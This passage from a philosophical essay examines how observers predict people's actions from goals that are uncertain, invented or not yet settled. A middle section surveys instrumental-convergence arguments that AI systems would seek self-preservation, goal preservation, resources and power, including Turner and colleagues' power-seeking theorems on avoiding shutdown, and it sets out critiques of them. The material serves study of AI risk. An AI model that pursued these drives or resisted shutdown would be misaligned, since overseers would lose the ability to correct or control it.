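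The experiments also asked for exact goals. In the bedroom study, people had to invent games that could be scored, and in the launching study their goals had to be objectively measurable. The researchers may have made some goals more exact when they translated them into programs. If someone describes a game as "throw balls into the bin", the programmer has to decide whether a ball that bounces out counts, which the game's inventor may never have considered.

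Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", are hard to translate into a program. They suggest using several programs, each with a probability. One might count only grades, while another also gave credit for learning something difficult. The probabilities could mean that the student has an exact standard the observer doesn't know, or that she hasn't settled on one herself. The calculation would be the same in both cases, so a good fit to her behaviour wouldn't show which was true.

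### Goals that people make up

In the models above, the observer relies on what people usually want, which works less well if people often invent new goals. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that they do, and that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they give people a structure for thinking and planning. In an MIT thesis, Chu (2023) says that the diversity of its goals sets human play apart from that of other animals.

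MIT's *What's the point of play?* illustrates the idea with the board game Clue. Players have to find out who committed a murder, where, and with what weapon. Before they have any evidence, they know that the answer must include a person, a place and an object. The problem is made up, but they can work out from it what kind of ideas to look for.

Invented goals can be very specific. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. A neighbour who saw him drive past several empty spaces near the entrance would have had little chance of guessing why. A model based on common goals would start by assuming that he wanted to park close to the door, since that is the most common reason for choosing a space. But once the neighbour knew about the challenge, she could predict that he would choose a space he hadn't used before, and work out when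 he would finish.

The example is therefore compatible with an endless list of exact goals. "Park in every space" combines familiar ideas, and a short program could check whether Wild had done it. The observer has difficulty because she can't prepare the list in advance. Before Wild thought of the challenge, he had no such goal to discover, and nobody could have learned from experience that it was likely.

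People can also change a goal they have made up. Wild could have decided halfway through that spaces reserved for motorcycles didn't count, or that he had to use the spaces in order. The launching study suggests one reason people might do this. They can write exact rules for a goal without knowing what it will be like to pursue it, and may want different rules once they have tried. Before playing, people's ratings of how difficult their goals would be showed no reliable relationship with how precise their shots had to be. After playing, there was a weak relationship (r = 0.22).

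An observer can treat each change as a switch from one exact goal to another, as in the changing-goals version of Baker and colleagues' maze model. If Wild began skipping motorcycle spaces, his neighbour could replace "every space" with "every car space" and predict his parking just as well. But she still wouldn't know whether he had a rule about motorcycle spaces from the beginning or had to decide when he came to the first one, because his earlier parking would have looked the same either way.

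## What can be predicted before the goal is known

An observer can often be more certain of what someone will do than of why. Gareth Wild's neighbour, for example, could predict his parking without knowing his exact rule.

### Averaging over goals

When the friend in the kitchen headed for the kettle, her host gave tea a probability of 0.71, a snack 0.06 and washing up 0.23. Suppose he now wants to predict whether she will turn on the tap. He doesn't have to decide what she is doing first. For each goal, he can estimate how likely she would be to turn on the tap if she had it, multiply this by the goal's probability, and add up the results:

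P(next act) = Σ P(next act | g) × P(g | evidence)

The sign Σ means that he adds up the products for all the goals g on his list.

| Goal | Probability of the goal | Probability that she turns on the tap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Snack | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Washing up | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.225 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.906 |

The host can be about 91% sure that the tap will be used, even though no single goal has a probability above 0.71, because tea and washing up both take water and have a combined probability of 0.94.

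He gains this extra confidence only because the likely goals agree about the next act. Suppose he instead wants to predict whether she will take a mug from the cupboard, and thinks the probability is 0.90 if she wants tea, 0.10 if she wants a snack and 0.02 if she wants to wash up. The same sum gives 0.65, so he is less sure that she will take a mug than that she wants tea.

Acts that suit several goals are easy to predict, but they reveal little about which goal the person has. If the friend turns on the tap, the probability that her goal is tea rises only from 0.71 to 0.74. If she takes a mug, it rises to 0.98.

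The prediction can also hold when the host's list is incomplete. Suppose he reserves 10% for goals he hasn't thought of. If none of them involves water, the probability that she uses the tap falls to 0.82. If the main one is filling a vase, the probability hardly changes. Even without a list, he could predict that she will use the tap if he thinks she is going to do something at the sink.

### Knowing the destination but not the route

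Sometimes an observer knows the goal but can't predict the next act. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. An observer who plays weakly can predict their moves only by looking for the best move himself, so in a given position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only how he expects the game to end.

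In Yudkowsky's other example, a visitor's friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She has no idea which way he will turn at each junction, but she is confident that they will reach the airport. She would be equally confident if he lived in another part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

With 20 junctions and three ways to go at each, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of turns. The passenger can't tell which one her friend will take, but she expects it to end at the airport. The calculation is like the one for the tap, with routes in place of goals. She can ignore the differences between the likely routes because they all end in the same place.

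A reader of the post objected that people can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, without crediting gravity with intelligence. Another pointed out that if somebody raised or blocked the hole, we would expect the ball to land elsewhere. But if somebody closed a road, the passenger would expect her friend to find another. She is relying on his ability to correct for obstacles, which doesn't have to be very sophisticated. A third reader gave the example of a thermostat, whose owner can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

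Yudkowsky says the passenger must assume that her friend wants her to catch her flight, can plan well enough to get her there, and knows the city. The observer at the chess match also assumes that Kasparov is skilled and wants to win. Both observers know what would count as success and have good reason to think the agent can achieve it.

An agent's competence is much less helpful for predicting the result when the observer doesn't know what the agent is trying to do. Suppose Kasparov plays a six-year-old, and a spectator thinks there is a 70% chance that he is trying to win and a 30% chance that he is letting the child win. Kasparov can bring about either result almost at will, so the spectator should be only about as confident that he will win as that he is trying to, which is about 70%.

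A rough idea of an agent's goal may be enough to predict some of its behavior. If a driver tells his passenger only that he is taking her out to dinner, she can predict that they will end up at a restaurant, but not which one. She can also predict that he will drive around roadworks, because he would do so whichever restaurant he had in mind.

A woman may know that a man wants to take her to dinner and that he is a good driver, but not whether he would run a red light to keep the reservation, or miss it to help an injured cyclist. Neither fact determines how he would rank these outcomes. The description "he wants to take me to dinner" belongs to what McCarthy calls an approximate theory, which is good enough for an ordinary evening.

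### Means that serve many ends

If a woman tells her neighbour that she is going abroad but not where, he can still predict that she will take her passport. Researchers who study advanced AI argue much more broadly that some means are useful for so many ends that an observer can expect an intelligent agent to pursue them even if he knows nothing about its final goals. They call this instrumental convergence.

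The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed AI systems would have certain basic drives. According to *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025), these included drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would increase the agents' chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. These intermediate goals were preserving themselves, keeping their current goals, improving their own thinking, improving their technology, and acquiring resources.

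Fourie compares such means to what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, where something is necessary for a certain end. For example, flour is necessary for someone who wants to bake bread. This explains why a particular goal might require a particular resource. The convergence claim is stronger, because the observer is supposed to predict the means without knowing the goal.

Bostrom also argues that because certain things would be useful to agents, agents will try to get them. Gallow (2024) objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if an AI system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, more resources might be useful to it, but stopping to gather them would delay the milk.

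Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and adds a question of degree. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Showing that power would be useful to an AI system is therefore not enough to predict that it would seize power from humanity.

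### Counting the goals that favour an action

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim about keeping options open. An agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. The observer knows how the states are connected but may not know the reward function. The observer finds the chance that an action is optimal by adding up the probabilities of all the reward functions for which it is optimal. This resembles the calculation for the tap, except that the agent never makes a mistake.

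A simplified example shows why having more options matters. A traveller comes to a fork in the road. The left road leads to one village and the right road to two, and she will settle permanently in whichever village she likes best. She values the three villages at 3, 2 and 1, but the observer doesn't know which village has which value. There are six ways to assign these values. Left is best in the two cases where its village is worth 3, and right is best in the other four.

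The proof uses the same idea. If an assignment makes left best, swapping the value of the left village with that of one particular village on the right makes right best. Each assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, whatever the numbers are. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another (the same structure with the states relabelled), then at least as many reward assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

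This requires the actions to lead to separate sets of states, each of which the agent can reach only by choosing the corresponding action now. If the traveller could go left and later cross over to the villages on the right, going left would not rule them out. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that covers more kinds of environments, but only for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

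"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate how some behaviour can be predicted before the goal is known. If a ghost kills the player, the game is over, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

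Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well it could do on average across them. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its state, its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can either stay or move permanently to a second state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. But seeking power isn't always optimal for most goals. A state's average can be high because agents with a few of the goals would do very well there, even though agents with most goals would do better elsewhere.

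The step from keeping options open to acquiring resources is less well supported. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

### Which goals are likely, and which options count?

The count in the village example predicts the traveller's choice only if every assignment of values is equally likely. If she is ill and the only doctor lives in the left village, it hardly matters that four of the six assignments favour going right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that designers usually try to give AI systems good reward functions.

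Thorstad illustrates the objection with a moral example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more of the possible assignments of values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

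Thorstad also argues that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the options. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never return to the outside. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that at least as many reward assignments favour entering it as favour staying outside.

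Agents probably wouldn't go to Dreamland, because they would see that its states are all much the same. Listing many similar states separately doesn't give an agent more reason to go to them, so counting states is probably a poor way to predict what agents will do. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers could use it to make them harmless.

Gallow instead models unknown desires by treating the value of each possible world as an independent random number, with the same average for every world and equal chances of falling above or below it. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's current desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

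The first of these biases arises because a gamble mixes good and bad outcomes, so its average value tends to be middling. When there are three or more options, a middling one is less likely to be the best.

Even odds between two acts are compatible with convergence, because an agent can be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans and still have a predictable first step. Suppose a woman has ten possible plans for the day, nine of which begin with getting cash. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, an observer should be 90% sure that she will get cash first. Gallow accepts that this gives an advantage to acts that allow more choices later. But those acts also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

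Other philosophers question the assumptions behind the convergence claim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve those ends. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the version that implies danger.

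### What survives of the convergence claim

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim against Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. His observer assumes only that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, and has no reason to think it favours any particular outcome over another.

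Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it.

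Most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can compare every possible pair and still correctly predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof can be illustrated with a friend who has won a trip to one of ten cities. Before the draw, she can either remove one city, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one city three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows her chances of going somewhere she likes.

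| What she likes | Remove one city | Triple one city's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten cities | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Only one of the ten cities | 0.11 | 0.25 |

She should remove the city she dislikes if she is easy to please, and improve the odds of the one she likes if she is hard to please. To predict her choice, an observer needs some idea of how many cities she likes, but he doesn't have to know which ones. He can't predict it by asking which offer gives her more power.

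Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive for most goals, unless the agent already expected to do well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. He thinks convergence may be much less useful for prediction in a world of many agents, where no agent can dominate and seeking power is risky. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have goals resembling randomly chosen ones.

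How much an agent must give up to get a means matters as much as how many goals it serves. A passer-by who sees a £20 note on the pavement will probably pick it up, because it takes almost no effort and he can use the money for nearly anything. Whether he would work all weekend for £200 is harder to predict, because it depends on what he needs the money for and what he had planned to do instead.

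The neighbour of the woman who is going abroad can predict that she will take her passport, because she needs it for every destination. He can also predict that she will get to the airport on time, as long as she is reasonably well organised. He can't predict whether she will pack sandals or a winter coat without knowing more about where she is going. He also can't predict whether she would cancel the trip if her sister fell ill, because that depends on how much the trip matters to her. Even if she told him exactly where she was going, he might not know whether she would cancel, and she might not have decided either.

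## Ends that the agent has not fully worked out

The woman going abroad may not know whether she would cancel her trip because she has never had to think about it. People can also have goals they haven't fully thought through. On Friday afternoon, Nina's brother wants to know whether she will need the car. She tells him that she wants a good evening with friends, but she hasn't chosen the friends or the place. When he asks what would make the evening good, she can only say that it should be relaxed.

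The usual theories of rational action start after the agent has worked out its ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, instrumental rationality requires people to take the necessary means to the ends they already have, and the maximising theory requires them to do whatever best advances all their ends together. The maximising theory also requires complete preferences, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them.

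Nina doesn't yet prefer dinner at home to a concert, or the reverse, but she doesn't seem indifferent either. A tiny advantage, such as a free drink at the concert, would sway someone who was indifferent, whereas Nina would still have to think about which kind of evening she wanted. Philosophers use this test, called the small-improvement argument, to argue that someone can lack a preference without being indifferent. The test isn't conclusive, because Nina may already have a definite ranking that she finds hard to identify.

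### Deciding what would count

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward" their ends, and many readers took him to mean that people choose only means. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among the few who hold that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, Nina is answering a question of fact when she works out which bus goes to the restaurant, and her practical question is what to do with her evening.

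In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) argues that Aristotle's phrase covers two different relationships. A cloak is a means to keeping warm because it helps cause a result the wearer has already settled on. But something can also be "toward" an end by being part of it. If Nina phones her friends, the call is a means to a good evening. If they then talk for three hours over dinner, the talk is most of what the good evening consists of, rather than a cause of it.

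An amusing evening is one of Wiggins's examples of an end that starts as a very vague description. The person's main problem is to find something that would satisfy the description and that she can do. Until she finds it, she cannot start looking for means to it.

The efficiency principle ranks routes to a destination, so it is harder to apply when the agent has not settled on one. Nina's brother can use it to predict how she will get to the concert hall, but not whether she will choose the concert. A phone call from the sofa would take the least effort, but she may not count that as an evening with friends.

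Wiggins also says that, for Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem. People wish for something because they think it good. If so, Nina can be wrong about what a good evening would be, and her brother has to predict her opinion even when it is mistaken. Wiggins writes about how people should deliberate and does not explain how an observer could tell what they will decide.

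### Specifying an end

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, gives the most developed account of this kind of reasoning. A specification adds details to an end, such as who, where, when and how. Whatever satisfies the detailed end must also satisfy the original. Nina might specify "a good evening with friends" as "an evening when Sam, Priya and I can talk", and then as "dinner at mine on Friday, finishing by eleven".

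Neither step is a deduction, since the idea of a good evening doesn't imply dinner. Dinner is also not a means that produces the good evening. Richardson therefore treats specification as an alternative both to applying rules and to choosing means. He adds that the ends people start with need not be strictly universal. If Nina's end were the rule "on every possible Friday, see friends", she would need a list of exceptions before she could accept it. She can hold the ordinary end of seeing friends on Fridays without having considered what she would do in a flood.

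Nina could specify her end in many ways, so she needs a way to choose among them. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's dissertation, says that a person's other ends are relevant to how she should specify any given end. Suppose Nina also wants to celebrate Sam's new job, include Priya, who is short of money, and be fresh for a run on Saturday. To judge an expensive restaurant by scoring it on each of these ends and adding up the scores, she would need a common scale for celebration, kindness and sleep.

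The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes how someone can decide without the scale for weighing her ends. She can adjust her ends until they support one another, using particular judgements to revise general aims and vice versa. Nina might decide that everyone will bring a dish to her flat and that Sam will choose the music. Celebrating Sam then no longer means going to an expensive restaurant, so it no longer conflicts with including Priya.

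Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, shows how much can depend on working out an end. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which passengers would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stops or changes. Many commuters would want such a system, but this description left out so much that someone had to finish deciding what to build before an engineer could even ask suppliers to bid on a part.

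Millgram also criticizes the view. His main worry is how to tell a good specification from a bad one. If the test is whether a person's ends fit together, someone has to explain what fitting together means and how she could find the best fit. In *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000), he examined a computer model that precisely defines coherence among beliefs. He argued that finding the most coherent set takes an unmanageable amount of computation, and that a set that scores almost as well may contain quite different beliefs.

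The same difficulty would arise for ends. Even with only 20 yes-or-no details to settle, Nina has 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. She doesn't compare them all, but stops at one that seems good enough. A slightly different starting point, such as Sam suggesting a picnic, might have led her to another. The criticism is about whether her choice is rational, but it matters for prediction too. If her brother knows her other ends, he can rule out the expensive restaurant, but he can't expect those ends to lead to a single plan.

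### How much is enough

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action III* that some ends have no exact boundary, using the example of baking a cake while listening to the radio. Suppose Nina is baking a cake for dinner and keeps stopping to listen. Her end leaves open how tasty the cake has to be and how soon it has to be ready, and there seems to be no moment at which one more millisecond of radio would ruin it. If she enjoys the programme, she may prefer one more millisecond at every moment, but if she always acts on that preference, she will never finish the cake.

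Tenenbaum denies the common view that there must be an ideal moment for Nina to stop listening, when she has heard as much as possible without harming the cake. On his theory, she may go back to baking even while she would rather keep listening, and at some point she has to use one of these permissions. She can therefore act rationally at every moment and still act irrationally over the whole hour. She is right to aim for "enough" radio and a "good enough" cake because an end like hers has no maximum, not because she lacks the brainpower to find one.

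His sharpest case comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A scientist permanently attaches a device to a woman's body that gives her electric shocks. She gets $100,000 each time she raises the setting, and she can never lower it. She can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems worth it. But at the highest settings she would gladly return all the money to have the device removed.

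Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting, with its payment, to the one before but prefers the first to the last. No utility function can represent these preferences, since each setting would need a higher utility than the one before, yet the last would need a lower utility than the first. A decision theorist will reply that she must revise a preference, and that there is a last setting at which she may rationally stop.

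Tenenbaum objects with a one-off offer. Suppose a woman's back already hurts as much as that last setting would, and somebody offers her $100,000 for an increase in pain that she can't detect. Accepting seems reasonable, but he argues that decision theory implies it is irrational. This is a strong objection if the two choices really are alike. A decision theorist might say that they aren't, or accept the odd result for the sake of consistency.

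In a note, Tenenbaum allows that there might be an exact moment to turn off the radio that he has no way of knowing. This makes almost no difference to Nina's brother, who can predict that she will listen for more than a few seconds and stop well before the whipped eggs collapse. He can't predict the exact moment, and assuming that one exists wouldn't improve his prediction.

### Ends that are never finished

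Sebastian Rödl's *Self-Consciousness*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes finite ends, which come from particular desires, from infinite ends, which are principles that unify what a person does. For example, Nina finishes baking a cake when it is ready, but she is still Priya's friend, and that friendship might unify Friday's dinner with helping Priya move house in March.

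An inexhaustible end of this kind helps predict what an agent will do over a long period. Nina's brother can expect her to see Priya again whether Friday goes well or badly, which he couldn't infer from "she wants to have dinner". But he can't predict from the friendship alone what the two of them will do. Rödl's distinction also doesn't settle whether the end is vague, since an inexhaustible end can be as exact as a thermostat's.

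Talbot Brewer argues in *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) that people learn the point of some activities, which he calls dialectical activities, by taking part in them. A participant has a partial grasp of what is good about the activity. Taking part improves her understanding, which guides what she does next. In a conversation, for example, Nina sits down to catch up with Sam, and half an hour later she realises that his new job frightens him. Helping him think it through is now what would make the evening good.

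A sceptic could say that Nina has swapped one goal for another, like the alien that changed direction in the maze. Brewer would say that she understands better what she wanted from the start, which was to talk with her friend properly. Her behaviour over dinner fits both descriptions, but they suggest different expectations. A new goal could be anything, whereas a clearer version of the old one should still look like an improvement on it. Her brother can't say in advance what she and Sam will end up discussing, but if Brewer is right, he has some reason to think that she won't spend the evening on something unrelated, such as her tax return.

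In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard writes about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. Suppose Sam loves chamber music. It bores Nina, but she suspects she is missing something. She suggests a concert, reads about the pieces beforehand, and is disappointed with herself when her mind wanders. She can't give a music lover's reasons for going, because she doesn't love the music. If she only wanted to please Sam, she wouldn't mind being bored.

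Callard calls Nina's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value Nina will fully grasp only if she succeeds. Callard contrasts aspiration like Nina's with ambition. An ambitious man who goes to concerts to impress his boss already understands what he hopes to get.

A predictor who relied on a list of what Nina enjoys now would be misled, because the concert would be near the bottom. Sam may be better able than Nina to judge which pieces she will come to like, since he already has the value she is trying to acquire. But Callard mainly asks how such a change can be rational, and an observer can't use her account to predict whether a particular aspirant will succeed or give up.

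### Why no list of desires is long enough

Even after Nina has settled on dinner for three, her brother can't deduce what she will do. Clarke's *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* gives the example of Bob, who wants a biscuit and believes that there are biscuits in the tin. This suggests that he will open the tin, all else being equal. But he may also believe that the biscuits are for a guest, which could stop him unless he thinks the guest has cancelled.

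One more belief or desire can always reverse a prediction based on an agent's beliefs and desires. As Clarke puts it, no finite number of beliefs and desires rationally necessitates that someone act in a given way. In ordinary logic, by contrast, an extra premise never undoes a valid conclusion. If all of Nina's friends live in Leeds and Priya is her friend, then Priya lives in Leeds, whatever else is true.

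An observer who ignores mental states and takes the teleological stance has the same problem. Somebody who knows only that Bob's action is directed at eating biscuits will expect him to reach into the tin, but not if the tin is locked, unless it has a large hole in the back. Clarke concludes that on either theory the observer must infer the most likely action from incomplete evidence.

This argument shows that a partial list of Nina's desires never guarantees what she will do. It doesn't rule out a complete set of desires, and an observer who knew that set, and knew it was complete, might be able to deduce her next act. Similarly, a chess program's move follows from its finite code and the position, but someone who has read only half the code can still be wrong about the move.

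People also don't seem to check every possible exception before they predict. Clarke thinks that people ascribe some goals so quickly that they can't be weighing evidence. In a 2005 study that he cites, experienced tennis players reacted to the direction of an opponent's serve within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement. He admits that players may be responding to details of the movement and not to a goal. In any case, such quick reactions are more useful for predicting a serve than for predicting what someone plans to do days later.

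### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a more radical argument. Suppose that a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this is what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

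x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both rules. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past use is 5. She can't settle this by pointing out that she learned to add by counting, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about her, in her past behaviour or in her mind, makes it true that she meant plus, which is a stronger claim than that nobody else could find out.

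The same argument applies to goals. Suppose Nina's brother knows how she responded to 30 invitations, and ten new kinds of invitation might arrive. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, rules that fit all 30 responses but differ about the ten new kinds. The number of such rules is unlimited if the number of new cases is. Under one of them, Nina wants good evenings with friends until her fortieth birthday and then wants to be alone.

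Dispositionalists reply that to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. The person would have said 125 if somebody had asked her yesterday, and this is a fact about her even though nobody asked. Kripke makes three objections. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes, so on this theory, if she habitually forgot to carry, she would be correctly following a different rule. Third, a fact about what she will say does not establish what she ought to say, as a rule must.

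Simon Blackburn answered some of this in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) by counting a wider range of dispositions. A person who forgets to carry is also disposed to check her work and to withdraw the answer when somebody shows her the mistake. This helps a good deal with error but less with very large numbers, because nobody knows what a person would say if her brain were big enough to hold them.

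Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) offers a way around this objection. Lewis held that some properties and relations are objectively more natural than others, and that when two of them fit what people do, people mean the more natural one. On this view, people mean addition because it is more natural than quus, and they don't have to choose it.

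Simplicity is an even better reply for someone who only wants to predict. Nina's brother needs to know what she will do, not what makes it true that she wants good evenings, and a rule that changes on her fortieth birthday deserves a very low prior. The goal-inference models of Baker and colleagues also give complicated goals low priors.

But simplicity is less helpful for predicting Nina's evenings than for predicting sums. No other rule as simple as addition fits the sums people do, whereas her brother can rule out the birthday rule and still have several ordinary ones left. "Relaxed" and "quiet enough to talk" may fit her past evenings equally well, and neither is strange or noticeably more complicated than the other. Yet a loud party full of old friends could fit the first description and not the second.

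### People are finite

The strongest objection to open-ended purposes is that people are finite systems. Nina has a finite brain and a finite life, and she can tell apart only finitely many situations. So in principle, someone could write down what she would do, or probably do, in every situation she could meet. The description would be enormous but finite. On this view, her purpose only looks open-ended because nobody has this description.

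The objection does defeat the extreme claim that a person could have complete preferences that no finite text can express. Some utility functions are like that, but a finite person can hardly hold one in her head. So if Nina has complete preferences over the situations she could meet, some finite description of them exists.

A description can exist without anyone knowing it. Nina can't read it off her own brain, so she still has to work out what she wants to do on Friday. Her brother doesn't use it either, and he predicted her last three birthday parties fairly well from a few facts about her friends and her budget. Everything the objection says can be true and a purpose can still be open-ended, in the sense that its specification is unavailable to the people concerned.

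A complete description of what Nina would do may also fail to specify her goal. If her brother asks her at four o'clock, after a bad day at work, she will say that she wants a quiet dinner. If Sam rings first and makes her laugh, she will say that she wants to go dancing. The description includes both answers and the conditions that lead to each, but it doesn't specify whether she wants the dinner or the dancing.

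Someone could take her real goal to be the answer she would give if she were calm and knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as laundering her desires. But she could become calm and well informed in different ways, such as talking to Sam or going for a walk, and her answer might depend on which she did. Picking one answer as her real goal adds something that the description of her brain didn't contain.

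The description also leaves out what Nina ought to count as success. It includes only that she would open a third bottle of wine at midnight and regret it at eight. Kripke's point about error applies here, though less decisively than in arithmetic, because whether the third bottle was a mistake depends partly on Nina, who may not have a settled view, while the right answer to 68 + 57 doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

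### Going on as she would

Nina's brother can still work out whether she is likely to need the car by continuing to specify her end from where she stopped. He starts from the little she has said, then thinks about whom she would invite and what her other ends rule out. If Priya is short of money and Nina is running on Saturday, he can drop the restaurant and the nightclub. He then asks which of the remaining evenings she would accept as a good one.

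Nina's brother has to judge what belongs in a good evening as she would, though he may prefer a film with nobody talking. Assuming that she will do what there is good reason to do is also risky, because she may overlook the reason or care little about it. In Kripke's solution to his puzzle, people count someone as meaning addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs often enough. Nina's brother grew up with her and has a similar feel for what belongs in a good evening, but people agree much less about evenings than about sums.

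The brother can then average over the ways Nina is likely to spend the evening, as the host averaged over tea and washing up. If Nina would take the car only to a concert across town, the chance that she needs it equals the chance that she chooses the concert. The brother's probabilities are about a decision Nina has yet to make, whereas the host's could be about a goal his friend already had.

Whether an end is hidden or unsettled affects what the agent does when something goes wrong. Suppose the concert sells out. If Nina had secretly set her heart on it, her brother should expect her to hunt for returned tickets or look for another concert. If she was still deciding, he should expect her to drop it and invite people round. An observer who treats an unsettled end as a hidden definite one will expect too much persistence and underestimate how much Nina's choice depends on who rings her first.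 If her brother asks her at four o'clock whether she needs the car, his question may make her decide.

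## Predicting people by reasons, roles and habits

People have several ways of predicting one another that make little or no use of the other person's goals. Nina's brother, for example, could have predicted more easily whether she would need the car by counting how often she had taken it. If she took it on two of the last ten Fridays, he could put the chance at about 20% without thinking about what she wanted. The more predictions these methods explain, the less reason there is to think that observers rely on open-ended purposes.

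### Doing what there is good reason to do

Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue in *The practical other* that young children understand most actions through what they call teleology. The observer notices something that would make the situation better and a way to bring it about, and expects people to do it because there is good reason to. For example, if it starts to rain at a birthday party and the cake is outside, a child can see that the cake ought to be under a roof and expect somebody to carry it in, without considering who wants it kept dry.

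On this account, reasons are facts, not states of mind. A hungry man has a reason to go to the cafeteria because the cafeteria has food and eating would do him good. If the cafeteria is closed, he has no good reason to go, even if he thinks it is open. Reasons are also public, so his hunger may give a colleague a reason to fetch him a sandwich.

People have good reason to do far more than they ever do, so the observer also has to consider who is able to act, who is responsible, and who can notice the relevant facts. If the man has just had a knee operation, she can expect him to stay in his chair and his colleague to go.

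In Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance, the observer asks whether an action is an efficient way to reach an end, but not whether the end is worth reaching. Perner and his co-authors start with the value of the end. A child who sees a cake out in the rain can therefore expect someone to rescue it before anybody moves. She relies on her own sense of what would be better, so she doesn't need to know what each guest wants. She still attributes a coarse goal to people, getting the cake out of the rain, but she doesn't attribute a desire to them.

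Assuming that people will do what they have good reason to do leads to wrong predictions when they are mistaken. In the standard false-belief test, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in one place, and somebody moves it while he is away. Children under about four usually say that Max will look where the chocolate is now, which is where he has good reason to look. Perner and colleagues suggest that older children reason counterfactually, predicting that Max will look where he would have good reason to look if the chocolate had not been moved.

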